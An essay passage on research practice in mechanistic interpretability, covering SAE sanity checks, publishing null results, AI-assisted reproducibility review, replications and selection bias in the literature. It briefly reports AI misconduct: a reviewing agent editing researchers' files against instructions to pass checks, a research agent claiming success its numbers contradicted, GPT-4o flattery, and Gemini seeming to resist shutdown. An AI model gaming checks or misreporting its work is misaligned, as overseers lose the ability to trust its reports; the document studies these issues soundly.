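Two papers support the idea that choosing features is difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) could partly predict from an SAE's weights which features would be easy to steer with. The predictions were weaker in deep layers, and in Qwen3-8B the method could distinguish features that worked from those that didn't, but could not identify the best of the working features.

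*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs find the right features in the first place, by training four types of SAE on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK SAEs recovered 3 of the 3,200. TopK's success showed that the task was possible, so the other types failed because of their method or training. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%.

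Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while fixing part of each SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for probing. A good score was therefore weak evidence that an SAE had found anything the model had learned, as it was with Heap and colleagues' random networks. ICML included their paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, in its 2026 programme.

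*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tries to identify more precisely why SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. It separates an SAE's encoder, which determines which features are active, from its dictionary of feature directions and examines which of the two causes the failure.

Some papers do report their null results. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE features to match symbols between formal proof languages. The features beat ordinary activations by 0.451 when matching Lean 4 with Metamath, but only by 0.048 with Isabelle. On a task with Java code, a simple comparison of text strings did slightly better than the SAE. An appendix called "What did not work" lists abandoned attempts, including a trial on 59 pairs of symbols whose result was reversed on the full set of 551. Such an appendix takes little work to write, and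 this one shows other researchers that 59 pairs were too few.

### Where to send a null result

A few calls for papers have invited null results more or less openly. The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability, held at ICML in 2024, welcomed them as a less standard kind of submission, alongside software and position papers. In 2026, BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language models, opened a special track for work that re-examines established results. Its call for papers acknowledges that such work is "typically challenging to publish" and asks for random baselines, effect sizes, and tests on other models and datasets.

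The workshop's Reproducibility Challenge suggests strengthening baselines, removing parts of a method to see which ones matter, testing a method in new settings, or changing how researchers evaluate it. BlackboxNLP says it welcomes negative results in all of these tracks, and it cites the steering paper as a sign that a negative result need not be final. That paper's three authors are all among the workshop's organisers.

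NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* sets up a track with the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an established venue for reproducibility studies. The track accepts confirmations, partial replications and failures to reproduce, and TMLR does the main reviewing.

| Outlet | What qualifies | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 workshop | Any work that improves understanding of a model's internals | Up to four or eight pages; due 29 May 2024 |
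| BlackboxNLP 2026 special track | Reproductions and checks of established interpretability results | Up to six pages plus references; reviewers and authors anonymous to each other; due at the end of July |
| NeurIPS 2026 reproducibility track | Studies of claims published in leading machine-learning venues since 2025 | TMLR must accept the paper between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026; authors present it at NeurIPS, but it stays a TMLR paper |

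None of the calls gives figures for submissions or acceptances, and there seems to be no public count of the null results submitted to them. It is too early to say whether inviting null results has changed what people submit.

The two calls from 2026 are for work on already published results, so a team that looked for a circuit behind an unstudied behaviour and found none has a result that fits neither. Only the 2024 workshop would clearly have considered such a result. The NeurIPS track would also exclude a new check of the IOI circuit, because the original paper is too old.

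Authors may worry about how a null result will look. *The State of Null Results* describes a 2024 Springer Nature survey of more than 11,000 researchers across the sciences. *The benefits of sharing null results* reports that, of the 1,228 respondents whose latest null-result paper a journal had accepted, 72% reported some benefit and 20% had concerns, mostly about their reputation or career. These figures are mildly encouraging, but they leave out everyone whose paper was rejected or who never wrote one.

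### Writing for AI systems

Some researchers now argue that recorded failures have become more valuable because AI systems can read them. Lee accepts that leaving failures unpublished once made sense, since finding someone else's failure often took more work than repeating it. A language model can search thousands of reports with little effort, so a team could use one to find out that others have abandoned an idea before spending months on it. Models may also learn from failures directly. In one chemistry study that Lee cites, adding failed reactions to the training data improved a model's predictions.

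Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, worries about what happens without such records. Systems that propose and test hypotheses automatically rely on a literature that looks too successful. Chauhan measures the problem with a "null result gap":

Δ = share of published claims presented as positive − share that hold up.

For psychology, Chauhan puts the first share at 92% and the second at 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. An AI system may then favour positive results when it retrieves papers, summarises them and judges its own ideas. Chauhan assumes that these stages multiply the bias by 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, or about 2.18 altogether.

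The 2.18 figure is illustrative. Chauhan based the three multipliers loosely on related studies, and any three numbers above 1 would show some amplification. The estimates of the gap come from psychology, drug discovery and cancer biology, so the gap in interpretability could be larger or smaller. Lee has designed an experiment to test whether records of failed clinical trials improve a model's forecasts, but has not run it.

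The concern is still plausible for circuits, because an AI agent that has read mostly successful papers may expect every behaviour to have a small circuit and keep changing the settings until it finds one. But publishing the failures may not be enough to prevent this. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers and never mentioned the problems, even though the corrections were already public.

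Lee warns that many careless null results might do more harm than the present lack of them. Suppose ten careless teams like the one described earlier all fail to find a circuit. The chance that the circuit exists drops from 50% to about 3% if their mistakes are independent, but only to 41% if all ten failed because of the same faulty setting in the same software, since they have then in effect run one experiment. An AI system that simply counted reports could lead researchers to give up on a circuit that exists.

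The better response is to make null results short and easy to check. Chauhan proposes a database with standard fields for each result's hypothesis, method, outcome, effect size, confidence interval, preregistration and origin. For a failed circuit search, the record should also include the positive control and the exact version of the code. People and AI systems could then ignore searches that missed a known circuit, and notice when several failures came from the same software.

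A record like this would take much less work than a paper, but somebody still has to fill it in. AI systems can search a forum post as easily as a conference paper, so the choice of outlet matters mainly for the author's career. Lee concedes that a new place to publish failures won't relieve the pressure on researchers unless hiring and promotion committees give them credit for using it.

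## Reviewing a paper with its code, and after publication

A record that includes the exact version of the code lets other people rerun an analysis, whether its result was null or positive. Peer reviewers rarely have time to rerun analyses, so they mostly judge the written paper.

### What the text leaves out

A reviewer who has only the text can check whether the conclusions follow from the reported numbers and whether an obvious control is missing, but not whether the program calculated those numbers as described, how many examples it used, or whether the code for every experiment exists. A reported correlation of 0.9 between a circuit and the full model, for example, could come from 20 prompts or 2,000. Polished writing makes such gaps harder to spot because it removes the unexplained details that would have prompted a question.

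Reviewers can answer these questions by opening the code and running it, but there is a lot they can't check this way. A repository contains what the team kept, so it usually omits the behaviours the team abandoned and the settings it tried first. Rerunning the code doesn't test the interpretation either. Someone who reran the code from the conflicting papers on group multiplication might have reproduced every number, even though both explanations were incomplete.

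### Thirty studies and their code

In *The Story is Not the Science* (February 2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues tested how much the code adds. They built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reviews interpretability research, on top of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. They gave it 30 research outputs of three kinds:

- ten attempts by an AI agent to replicate known results, such as the IOI circuit;
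- ten studies by an AI agent of open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm or why it struggles to write a set number of words;
- ten repositories from human researchers, including work on editing facts stored in GPT models.

The system checked each output in three ways. For coherence, it compared the plan, code, results and conclusions with one another. For reproducibility, a fresh session of the model repeated the experiments from the plan and code, without seeing the report, so that it couldn't copy the expected answer. Another agent then compared the new results with the old, allowing numbers to differ by up to 5%. For generalisability, an agent had up to three tries to find another model or new data on which the finding held, and one success was enough.

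More than 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. Human judges using the same checklist found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, plus 51 that the judges missed. The table shows some of the cases.

| Study | What was wrong or unclear | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Acronyms (AI agent) | The code scored the circuit on the first 20 examples only | MechEvalAgent |
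| IOI (AI agent) | The report said the results "strongly" supported the circuit, which kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference | Both, but the judge said only that the justification was insufficient |
| Unanswerable questions (AI agent) | Removing the circuit had 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts | MechEvalAgent; the judge again noted only weak justification |
| Instructions in several languages (AI agent) | A neuron's reported support of +0.13 came from the translation task alone, not from the average over all tasks | The judge |
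| Erasing concepts (human researchers) | The repository had no code for two sets of published results | Both |
| Tracking characters' beliefs (human researchers) | A notebook file would not open | Both |

In the IOI case, the team suspects that the research agent had memorised the published account, which would explain why it reported success when its own measurement had failed. A reviewer who knew the circuit might be just as inclined to accept the conclusion.

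Reading the code can also show that a suspicion is unfounded. In a study of how models represent uncertainty, a judge objected that the agent had switched to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason. The code switched models only if the first one failed to load. The agent should have explained this in its report, but it had not searched for a model that gave a better result.

### The acronym circuit

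In the acronym study, an AI agent tried to replicate a published account of how GPT-2 completes phrases such as "Chief Executive Officer" with "CEO". The agent reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. MechEvalAgent repeated the work, found an overlapping circuit and got 0.72. The relative difference is

(0.72 − 0.66) / 0.66 ≈ 9%,

which exceeds the 5% limit, and a discrepancy appeared in all three of the system's runs. The cause was the unreported restriction to the first 20 examples, which came from a single line of code. The instructions called for the whole dataset, but the human judge found nothing wrong.

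The restriction made the circuit's result look slightly worse. The difference is small for a sample of this size. If each example contributes one point to the correlation, the 95% interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.31 to 0.85, which includes 0.72. The serious fault is that readers would have taken 0.66 for a measurement on the full dataset. In another study, the first 20 examples might happen to suit the circuit, and readers couldn't tell from the text.

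### What the failure rates measure

These percentages do not estimate how often published interpretability papers are wrong. An AI agent produced 20 of the 30 outputs, and the ten human repositories were not a random sample of the literature. The human repositories passed 78.9% of checklist items, only slightly more than the agent's work at about 75%, and many failures had little to do with the conclusions.

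Common reproducibility failures included missing packages, models that would not load and arrays of the wrong shape. Research agents often fixed such errors in the next block of code. The checklist also penalised duplicated code. An output counted as failing if it failed any item in any of three runs, which makes a high failure rate easy to reach. There were up to 11 reproducibility items, and an output with an independent 10% chance of failing each of 11 items would fail at least one 69% of the time (1 − 0.9¹¹).

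The coherence figure depends heavily on a single item, which requires error bars or another measure of uncertainty. All 20 of the agent's outputs and four of the human repositories failed it. That is 24 out of 30, or 80%, the same share that failed on coherence overall, so every output with a coherence failure seems to have lacked a measure of uncertainty. This is a weakness, but it doesn't mean that the conclusions contradict the data.

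The comparison with human judges has limits too. Three of the paper's authors served as judges, with only one judge per output, so agreement between judges is unknown. They gave MechEvalAgent's assessments an average of more than 4.7 out of 5, but their own team had built the system. The count of 51 extra problems is also uncertain, because an appendix gives averages per project that add up to about 137 problems found only by the system, and the paper does not explain the difference.

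MechEvalAgent agreed with the judges on more than 80% of items, but most items passed. The full checklist has 23 items, four of which do not apply to human repositories, so there were at most 650 judgements. If each of the 87 problems was one failed item, the judges passed roughly 85% of the items, and a program that passed everything would have agreed with them about that often. The 67 problems that both MechEvalAgent and the judges found are better evidence that the system works, because such a program would have found none.

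The team also tested two restricted versions, one that could read only the final report and one that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the judges fell to about 45% on average. These versions tended to fail too many items, because they could not check whether a result would reproduce and often assumed that it would not. The experiment shows that the text lacks information a reviewer needs, but not that polished writing wins over AI reviewers.

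The system needed supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited the researchers' files to make a check pass, even though its instructions forbade this. The team restricted its access and used version control to detect changes. The system also tended to treat ambiguities in the checklist as reasons to pass an item.

Despite these problems, a system like this could be useful because it is fast. The judges needed 2.2 hours per output on average and 3.35 hours for a human repository, which MechEvalAgent checked in around an hour. At 3.35 hours each, checking the 21,575 submissions NeurIPS received in 2025 would take about 72,000 hours, or 36 years of full-time work. But speed doesn't make the system a replacement for people. In quantitative social science, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) found that people with AI help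 assessed reproducibility better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI.

### Reviewing that continues

Even a thorough review before publication is limited by what people know at the time. The circuit tests that exposed problems with IOI appeared after the paper did, so its reviewers could not have asked for them. In a position paper at the language-processing conference ACL in July 2026, Lan and colleagues therefore propose "continuous reviewing" as a supplement to peer review. On a shared platform, researchers could comment at any time on a published result, even a single plot, and attach replications, failed replications and partial results.

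They give an example from LessWrong, where a commenter re-tested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing, a strict method that swaps in activations the hypothesis treats as interchangeable. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, and the commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers. This result is too little for a paper, but it would be useful to anyone planning to build on the circuit. On the platform, it would appear next to the original claim, where someone else could finish the work.

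The platform would also host guidelines that anyone could challenge. Someone might propose that every circuit study include a certain test, and others would attach experiments as evidence for or against the proposal. Biology and medicine have successful precedents. MIAME lists the minimum information researchers must report about a microarray experiment, and GRADE is a framework for rating the certainty of medical evidence.

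Lan and colleagues use an invented audit to illustrate what guidelines could achieve. A hospital wants to use a model that flags patients' descriptions as urgent if they suggest a heart attack, and researchers claim that activation patching has identified the components responsible. The auditors inspect the prompts, rerun part of the experiment and get similar effects. Then they notice that the researchers measured only the probability of "urgent". When the auditors recalculate the results using the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", several components have almost no effect or the opposite effect.

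Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the model can answer "urgent", "routine" or "unclear", with logits of 1, 1 and 2. The probability of "urgent" is

e¹ / (e¹ + e¹ + e²) ≈ 21%.

Suppose patching a component lowers the logit for "unclear" from 2 to 0 and leaves the logits for "urgent" and "routine" equal. The probability of "urgent" doubles to 42%, but the probability of "routine" does too, so the component does not affect the choice between them. A careful reader could see from the text that the probability of "urgent" is a questionable measure, but would need the code or the raw outputs to find out whether using it changed the conclusion.

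### Tracing a claim to its evidence

The proposal would link each claim to the plots, experiments and assumptions that support it, whereas ordinary citations point to whole papers. Those plots, experiments and assumptions would in turn link to their own support. For IOI, the claim that the circuit explains most of the behaviour would link to the faithfulness score of 87%, and the score would link to the decisions to ablate whole heads and use averages. When Miller and colleagues showed that these decisions change the score, everyone who relied on the claim could have received an alert.

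Tracing a claim this way also shows how doubt builds up over a long argument, which a reader who finds each step plausible may not notice. If a conclusion needs four independent assumptions and each is 90% likely to hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could trace the links and calculate such scores. They treat the scores as suggestions for people to check, which is sensible because the inputs would often be guesses and the assumptions would rarely be independent.

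To encourage this work, each user would have a public profile listing their reviews, replications, corrections and negative results, much as programmers display their work on GitHub. A student who stopped halfway through a project could post the partial result and still get credit if someone else completed it. At present, the second researcher would probably never learn that the first had started.

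### Would researchers use it?

Some people argue that researchers who can steer a model with a feature don't need an audited explanation of it, because practical success is enough. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define success and check that the benchmark resembles real use. Others worry that standards would stifle new methods, and they answer that guidelines should be minimal and that users should remove any they can't justify. They concede that it is hard to set a fixed threshold for some things, such as how well steering works. In those cases, they would ask authors to test on realistic benchmarks and state how uncertain the result is.

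Others think it is too early for standards, or that the methods change too quickly. Lan and colleagues expect general techniques such as activation patching to last, just as good programming habits outlast particular tools, and they warn that a larger field would be harder to organise later. Their argument that techniques will last is convincing for patching but less so for SAEs, because Google DeepMind's team stopped prioritising basic SAE research while researchers were still working out how to evaluate SAEs.

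A bigger problem is that the platform has no users yet, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge. They hope to gauge interest through surveys and workshops. Employers have little reason to value replications listed on a site that few people use. The platform would also let users vote on content, and users could favour an appealing account as easily as reviewers do. Lan and colleagues propose to limit this by giving more weight to reasoned arguments and offering a view restricted to verified experts.

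In *zroe1's Shortform*, Zephaniah Roe described checking an AI safety paper that had earned more than 100 points from LessWrong readers and finding it "mostly false". Roe found that its good statistics depended on a very specific way of evaluating the result. This suggests that votes are a poor filter, but Roe declined to name the paper, so nobody else can confirm the finding. Roe estimated that a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could cover most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year. One person asked in reply whether Roe had contacted the authors, since a replication can fail because the paper left out a detail.

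### What Second Look Research has repeated

Roe now helps supervise fellows at Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety studies. It ran a fellowship in the summer of 2026, and *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* lists some of the results. Fellows have replicated experiments on whether models admit to using hints when they write out their reasoning, and whether they can use meaningless filler words to do extra hidden reasoning. For the first replication, described in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models and supported the original finding. Replications of two other studies were still to come.

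None of the listed replications is of a circuit, but one examines activations. In 2025, Lindsey asked Anthropic's Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. The word's representation was stronger when they were asked to think about it. In *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, Second Look's fellows repeated the experiment on 14 open models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters.

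To measure the representation, the fellows asked each model to describe the word, recorded an activation and subtracted the average for other words. They compared the resulting direction with the model's activations while it copied the sentence. Lindsey's layer-by-layer comparison had used zero similarity as its baseline, but the fellows used a stricter one, the range of similarities for unrelated words. In all 14 models, the similarity rose above this range when the model was told to think about the word.

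The replication also led the fellows to doubt that the effect requires a model to reflect on its own state. The effect appeared in a model with only 270 million parameters and showed no clear trend with size, although they tested too few models to rule one out. The instruction may simply mark the coming words as worth attending to, as Lindsey had already suggested. Nobody has yet traced the attention heads that would do this, so this simpler explanation is still a hypothesis.

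The fellows' results for the Gemma models were very noisy until they subtracted an average activation, because a few extremely large values dominated the comparison. They show the results with and without the subtraction, so readers can judge the correction for themselves.

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, which did not come from Second Look, tests another claim from the same work by Lindsey and reports finding no introspection in a large open model. This counts against the idea that all large chat models can introspect, but Lindsey could still be right about Claude. Labelling the whole paper "replicated" would hide the difference between the two claims' results, which is a good reason to attach replications to individual claims, as Lan and colleagues propose.

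The fellows often found that a paper's code was incomplete, used different settings from the paper or was not public. Once they had working code, testing another model could take a single command, at a cost of up to about $5,000. Writing up the results could take longer than the programming. The group expected to continue in the autumn with one part-time undergraduate.

### Questions for a reviewer

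A reviewer with a few hours can start with the checks that take minutes and leave the rerun until later.

1. Do the files open, and is there code for every experiment in the paper? This would catch the missing experiments in the concept-erasing repository and the broken notebook in the one on beliefs.
2. Does the program use all the examples the authors describe? In the acronym study, one line of code limited it to the first 20.
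3. Does each average cover everything the text claims? The neuron's +0.13 came from one task out of several.
4. Do the conclusions agree with the numbers? A circuit that keeps −4.2% of the logit difference does not support the IOI account.
5. Does removing the circuit do more damage than removing random parts of the same size? The circuit for unanswerable questions did less.
6. Do the important components stay important under another reasonable measure? In the invented heart-attack audit, several did not.
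7. Does a fresh run by someone who hasn't seen the results come within a margin fixed beforehand? This can reveal steps or settings that the authors left out.
8. For a paper that is already public, which of its claims have people tested since, and on which models? This guards against treating a finding about Claude as a fact about all language models.

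## Judging from published papers how interpretable models are

A reviewer can apply those questions to one paper at a time. They aren't enough for someone who reads fifty papers to find out how interpretable language models are, because all fifty could pass and still be a poor sample of what researchers tried.

### What a reader of the literature sees

Suppose researchers study 400 behaviours. The model uses a clean mechanism, meaning one that a short account describes accurately, for 100 of them and a messy mechanism for the other 300. If teams publish 60% of their clean findings and 5% of their messy ones, the literature will contain 60 clean findings and 15 messy ones. A reader who counts them will think that 80% of behaviours have a clean mechanism, when the true figure is 25%.

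In general, if a share p of behaviours has a clean mechanism, and teams publish clean and messy findings with probabilities a and b, the clean share of the literature is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

With p = 0.25, a = 0.6 and b = 0.05, this is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.0375), or 80%. The inputs are invented, and nobody seems to have measured any of them for interpretability.

Only the ratio of a to b matters. If teams published half as much of both kinds, the literature would shrink but the 80% would stay the same. In odds, the calculation is a single multiplication:

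odds in the literature = p / (1 − p) × a / b.

Here the odds are 1/3 × 12, or four clean findings for every messy one. Later selection multiplies these odds again. If readers are twice as likely to come across a clean paper as a messy one, because people cite and teach it more, the odds become eight to one and the apparent share of clean findings rises to 89%.

Estimating p from the literature requires the ratio, and other fields give very different values for it. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* reports that drug companies published 98% of positive antidepressant trials and 48% of negative ones. *Publication bias, time-lag bias, and place-of-publication bias in social intervention research* cites Franco and colleagues' finding that researchers published 61.5% of strong positive results and 20.5% of null ones from social-science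 experiments. The gap that Scheel and colleagues found between ordinary psychology papers and registered reports would imply a ratio of about 31 if selection caused all of it, which it probably didn't. The table applies each ratio to a literature in which 80% of findings are clean.

| Source of the ratio | a / b | Implied p |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 80% |
| Antidepressant trials | 2.0 | 66% |
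| Social-science experiments | 3.0 | 57% |
| The invented example | 12 | 25% |
| Psychology, if selection explains the whole gap | 31 | 12% |

The same literature is therefore compatible with models that are mostly easy to explain and with models that mostly aren't.

### Messy results that look clean in print

The formula leaves out a second distortion, which is that papers can present negative or questionable results as positive. The antidepressant study could measure this because companies must register every trial they intend to use for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of 105 trials, the FDA considered 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. The companies published 52 of the positive trials and 25 of the other 52. Ten of those 25 appeared positive because the papers omitted unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a secondary one.

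A reader of the published papers would have counted 62 positive trials out of 77, or 81%, although only half of all the trials were positive. Missing papers alone would have raised the share from 50% to 68%, and rewriting raised it further to 81%. Five more papers reported a negative result but claimed in the abstract that the treatment worked.

Something similar could happen with circuits if a team explains part of a behaviour and presents the result as the circuit for all of it. A reader would count that finding as clean, even though it would be messy under the formula.

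### Why replication doesn't reveal the missing papers

Rerunning published studies would not reveal how selective the literature is. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022) explains that researchers usually calculate the replication rate from published significant results, so it doesn't depend on how many null results went unpublished. Every published circuit could replicate even if only 5% of behaviours had a circuit. The paper adds the caveat that a bias against null results may tempt researchers to manipulate their analyses until something looks significant.

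A low replication rate doesn't prove selective publication either. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) calculates that if no study in a field had a real effect, only 2.5% of replications would succeed, even if journals published everything.

That paper also shows that statisticians can sometimes estimate relative publication probabilities, and so the ratio a reader needs, from the published results themselves. The method uses each study's z-statistic, which is its estimate divided by its standard error. Circuit papers have no common statistic like this, because many don't report uncertainty and a faithfulness score means different things under different ablations.

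### Data that would help

The most useful data would be complete logs of attempts, like the FDA's. Redwood Research had a good opportunity to produce one with REMIX, a programme in which many participants investigated behaviours of small language models, but it doesn't seem to have published a tally of how many behaviours they explained. Even a full tally would have covered only selected behaviours, because Redwood had criteria for choosing them. It asked the public to suggest suitable ones in *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics*, and gave the example of completing "Big Government Agency (" with "BGA".

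A survey could cover projects that nobody logged by asking researchers about the last five behaviours they tried to explain, how each attempt ended and whether they published it. The answers would give rough values for p, a and b, although people forget failures and may disagree about what counts as clean. No such survey of interpretability researchers appears to exist. The closest is Springer Nature's survey across the sciences. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* describes 1,489 respondents who had null results and thought it important to share them, but had never tried. Of these, 69% thought journals were unlikely to accept them, and 52% didn't know where to send them. If interpretability researchers think the same way, b could be low even if reviewers are fair.

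Random samples of behaviours would remove the researcher's choice of target, but none seem to exist for language models. The nearest substitute is a problem set by someone else. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, posed two in 2023, each asking people to work out what rule a network had been trained on and how the network worked. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* solved the first. For the second, which used a transformer, it explained how the network labelled its inputs but didn't find the original rule, and argued that the network had never learned that rule. Anyone counting successes would have to decide whether to include the second result.

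A sample of behaviours from one model is also weak evidence about other models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that nobody has defined a representative sample of language models. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the preceding token, using nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads appeared at about the same stage of training in every size, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied more. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they do for the model. Still, the result suggests that even a simple mechanism that one would expect most language models to need can generalise well in some respects and not in others.

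### Is the field too pleased with itself?

Casper argued in 2023 that papers on circuits rarely explained how the researchers had chosen a task, so a team could have tried several and kept the one that worked. Casper also argued that the tasks were so simple that a person could guess the mechanism in advance, whereas people use neural networks precisely for problems where they can't. Casper found most of the explanations fairly convincing, but objected that they concerned convenient targets and had produced few tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives.

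Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and call the returns "roughly nonexistent". They list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including saliency maps, labels for single neurons in BERT, and SAEs. Another example is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, but these did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks has used in his own research.

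Hendrycks and Hiscott's examples are real, but a list of disappointments also leaves out how many attempts were made in total. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists successes. For instance, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another family of language models, and work on unusual tokens improved image models. Potts counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes the record look better than it would for circuits alone. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider only mechanistic work, so the two lists hardly contradict each other.

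Potts concedes most on safety, where he is optimistic about the long run but says he still has no success story to point to. In 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions it gave the model. As far as the public knows, nobody had to find a circuit in the model to notice or fix the problem.

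In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal, while saying that others might still succeed at it. The team thinks that networks have some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. It attributes past successes to the legible part. If that is right, researchers have been describing the parts of each model that are easiest to describe, and this selection adds to the selection between papers.

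The team now wants researchers to test their ideas on "proxy tasks", measurable stand-ins for a real safety problem, and to try simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist shutdown, the team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the team clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so nobody had to examine its activations.

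Proxy tasks make it harder to mistake an attractive story for progress, but they don't remove selection. The team lets exploratory projects choose a task after they have their findings, which leaves much of the freedom that preregistration is meant to limit. It also aims to drop a direction that shows no promise within about two weeks. This is a sensible use of time, but it will produce many abandoned projects that readers never hear about unless someone logs them.

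Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that it makes it easier to distinguish hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, and is more likely to remain useful when models change. He cites recent work in which his team explained behaviours about as complex as IOI with around half a dozen attention channels and neurons, while the IOI circuit has 26 heads of 64 channels each. However, the team had trained new models to have few connections, and Gao says that randomly chosen neurons in them are generally much harder to understand than those in the published circuits.

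Gao, who works in the field, also describes an incentive problem. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, so researchers use weaker ones. Progress means passing a slightly stricter test, but the resulting circuit may look no more impressive than earlier ones, and nobody wants to write that paper. He thinks the field should value rigour more.

One reader replied that a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and must somehow rule out hidden structure that would invalidate an answer. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that judging interpretability against simpler tools favours methods that beat those tools over methods that produce understanding. That would give the literature a different bias, towards useful tricks that nobody can explain.

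### Three claims that people run together

Much of this dispute is hard to follow because people move between three claims: that the literature is selected, that current methods are weak, and that models are inherently hard to understand. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, if 90% of behaviours had clean mechanisms and clean findings were twelve times as likely to be published, they would make up 99% of the literature. Selection would be severe but would barely mislead readers.

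Even a complete log can't separate weak methods from difficult models. Let d be the chance that a method finds a clean mechanism when there is one, and assume it never reports one that isn't there. The success rate in the log is then

p × d.

A success rate of 25%, close to what Anthropic reported for attribution graphs, could mean that a quarter of the mechanisms are clean and the method finds them all, or that all of them are clean and it finds a quarter. To estimate what share of clean mechanisms the method finds, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know.

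| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The literature is selected | Teams publish clean findings more often than messy ones | Most published findings are clean |
| Current methods are weak | They miss mechanisms that somebody planted | They fail on a behaviour nobody understands |
| Models are inherently hard to understand | Many methods that find planted mechanisms still fail, or a proof that no short explanation exists | One family of methods keeps failing |

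The case for selection is plausible but indirect. It rests on researchers' descriptions of their incentives, on admissions such as Anthropic's that its published cases were a biased sample, and on measurements from other fields, which are not all consistent. The Swedish study that cites Franco and colleagues found no difference between the numbers of significant and non-significant findings in research within health services, although it covered only published articles.

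There is much better evidence that current methods are weak. In a test by Korznikov and colleagues, most types of SAE missed most of the planted features. SAE probes did worse than linear probes at DeepMind, and different defensible analyses of the same behaviour gave conflicting circuits. Gao, who is optimistic about full understanding, agrees that no method passes the strictest tests.

The claim that models are inherently hard to interpret is the hardest to establish. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that nobody could compress a model that occupies terabytes into a paragraph, because if a short description were enough, the model wouldn't need to be so large. This is convincing for a whole model but less so for a single behaviour, which may use a small part of what the model has learned. They reasonably reply that a short account may leave out rare cases, where the danger often lies. They also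 note that people can't explain why they chose one parking space over another, but researchers can inspect a model's neurons, whereas drivers can't inspect their own. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* emphasises this advantage over biology, where measurements are imperfect and many experiments are impossible. As an interpretability company, Goodfire has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about access is correct.

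Access to all of a network's weights isn't always enough to understand it, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found with some very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, includes networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. By ARC's standard, an explanation should let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on many examples. For a network with 10 parameters, the calculation gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC more or less understood a network with 32 parameters, but did not fully understand one with 432.

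That failure was only partial. ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons did, such as tracking the largest number so far or the largest apart from one recent entry. It also built a network by hand on the same principle. The handmade network was right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But most of the other neurons had denser connections, and ARC couldn't match them to the handmade design. A team with a looser standard could have published the five neurons as a neat circuit, and a reader would have counted it as a success.

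The result could mean that the trained network has no short explanation or that ARC lacked the right method. If somebody later meets ARC's standard on the same 432 parameters, we will know that ARC lacked the right method. Continued failure would be harder to interpret, because an untried method might still work. Gao's sparse models suggest that the difficulty also depends on how a network is trained. If so, "inherently" is too strong a word for at least part of that difficulty.

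### Relying on interpretability as safety evidence

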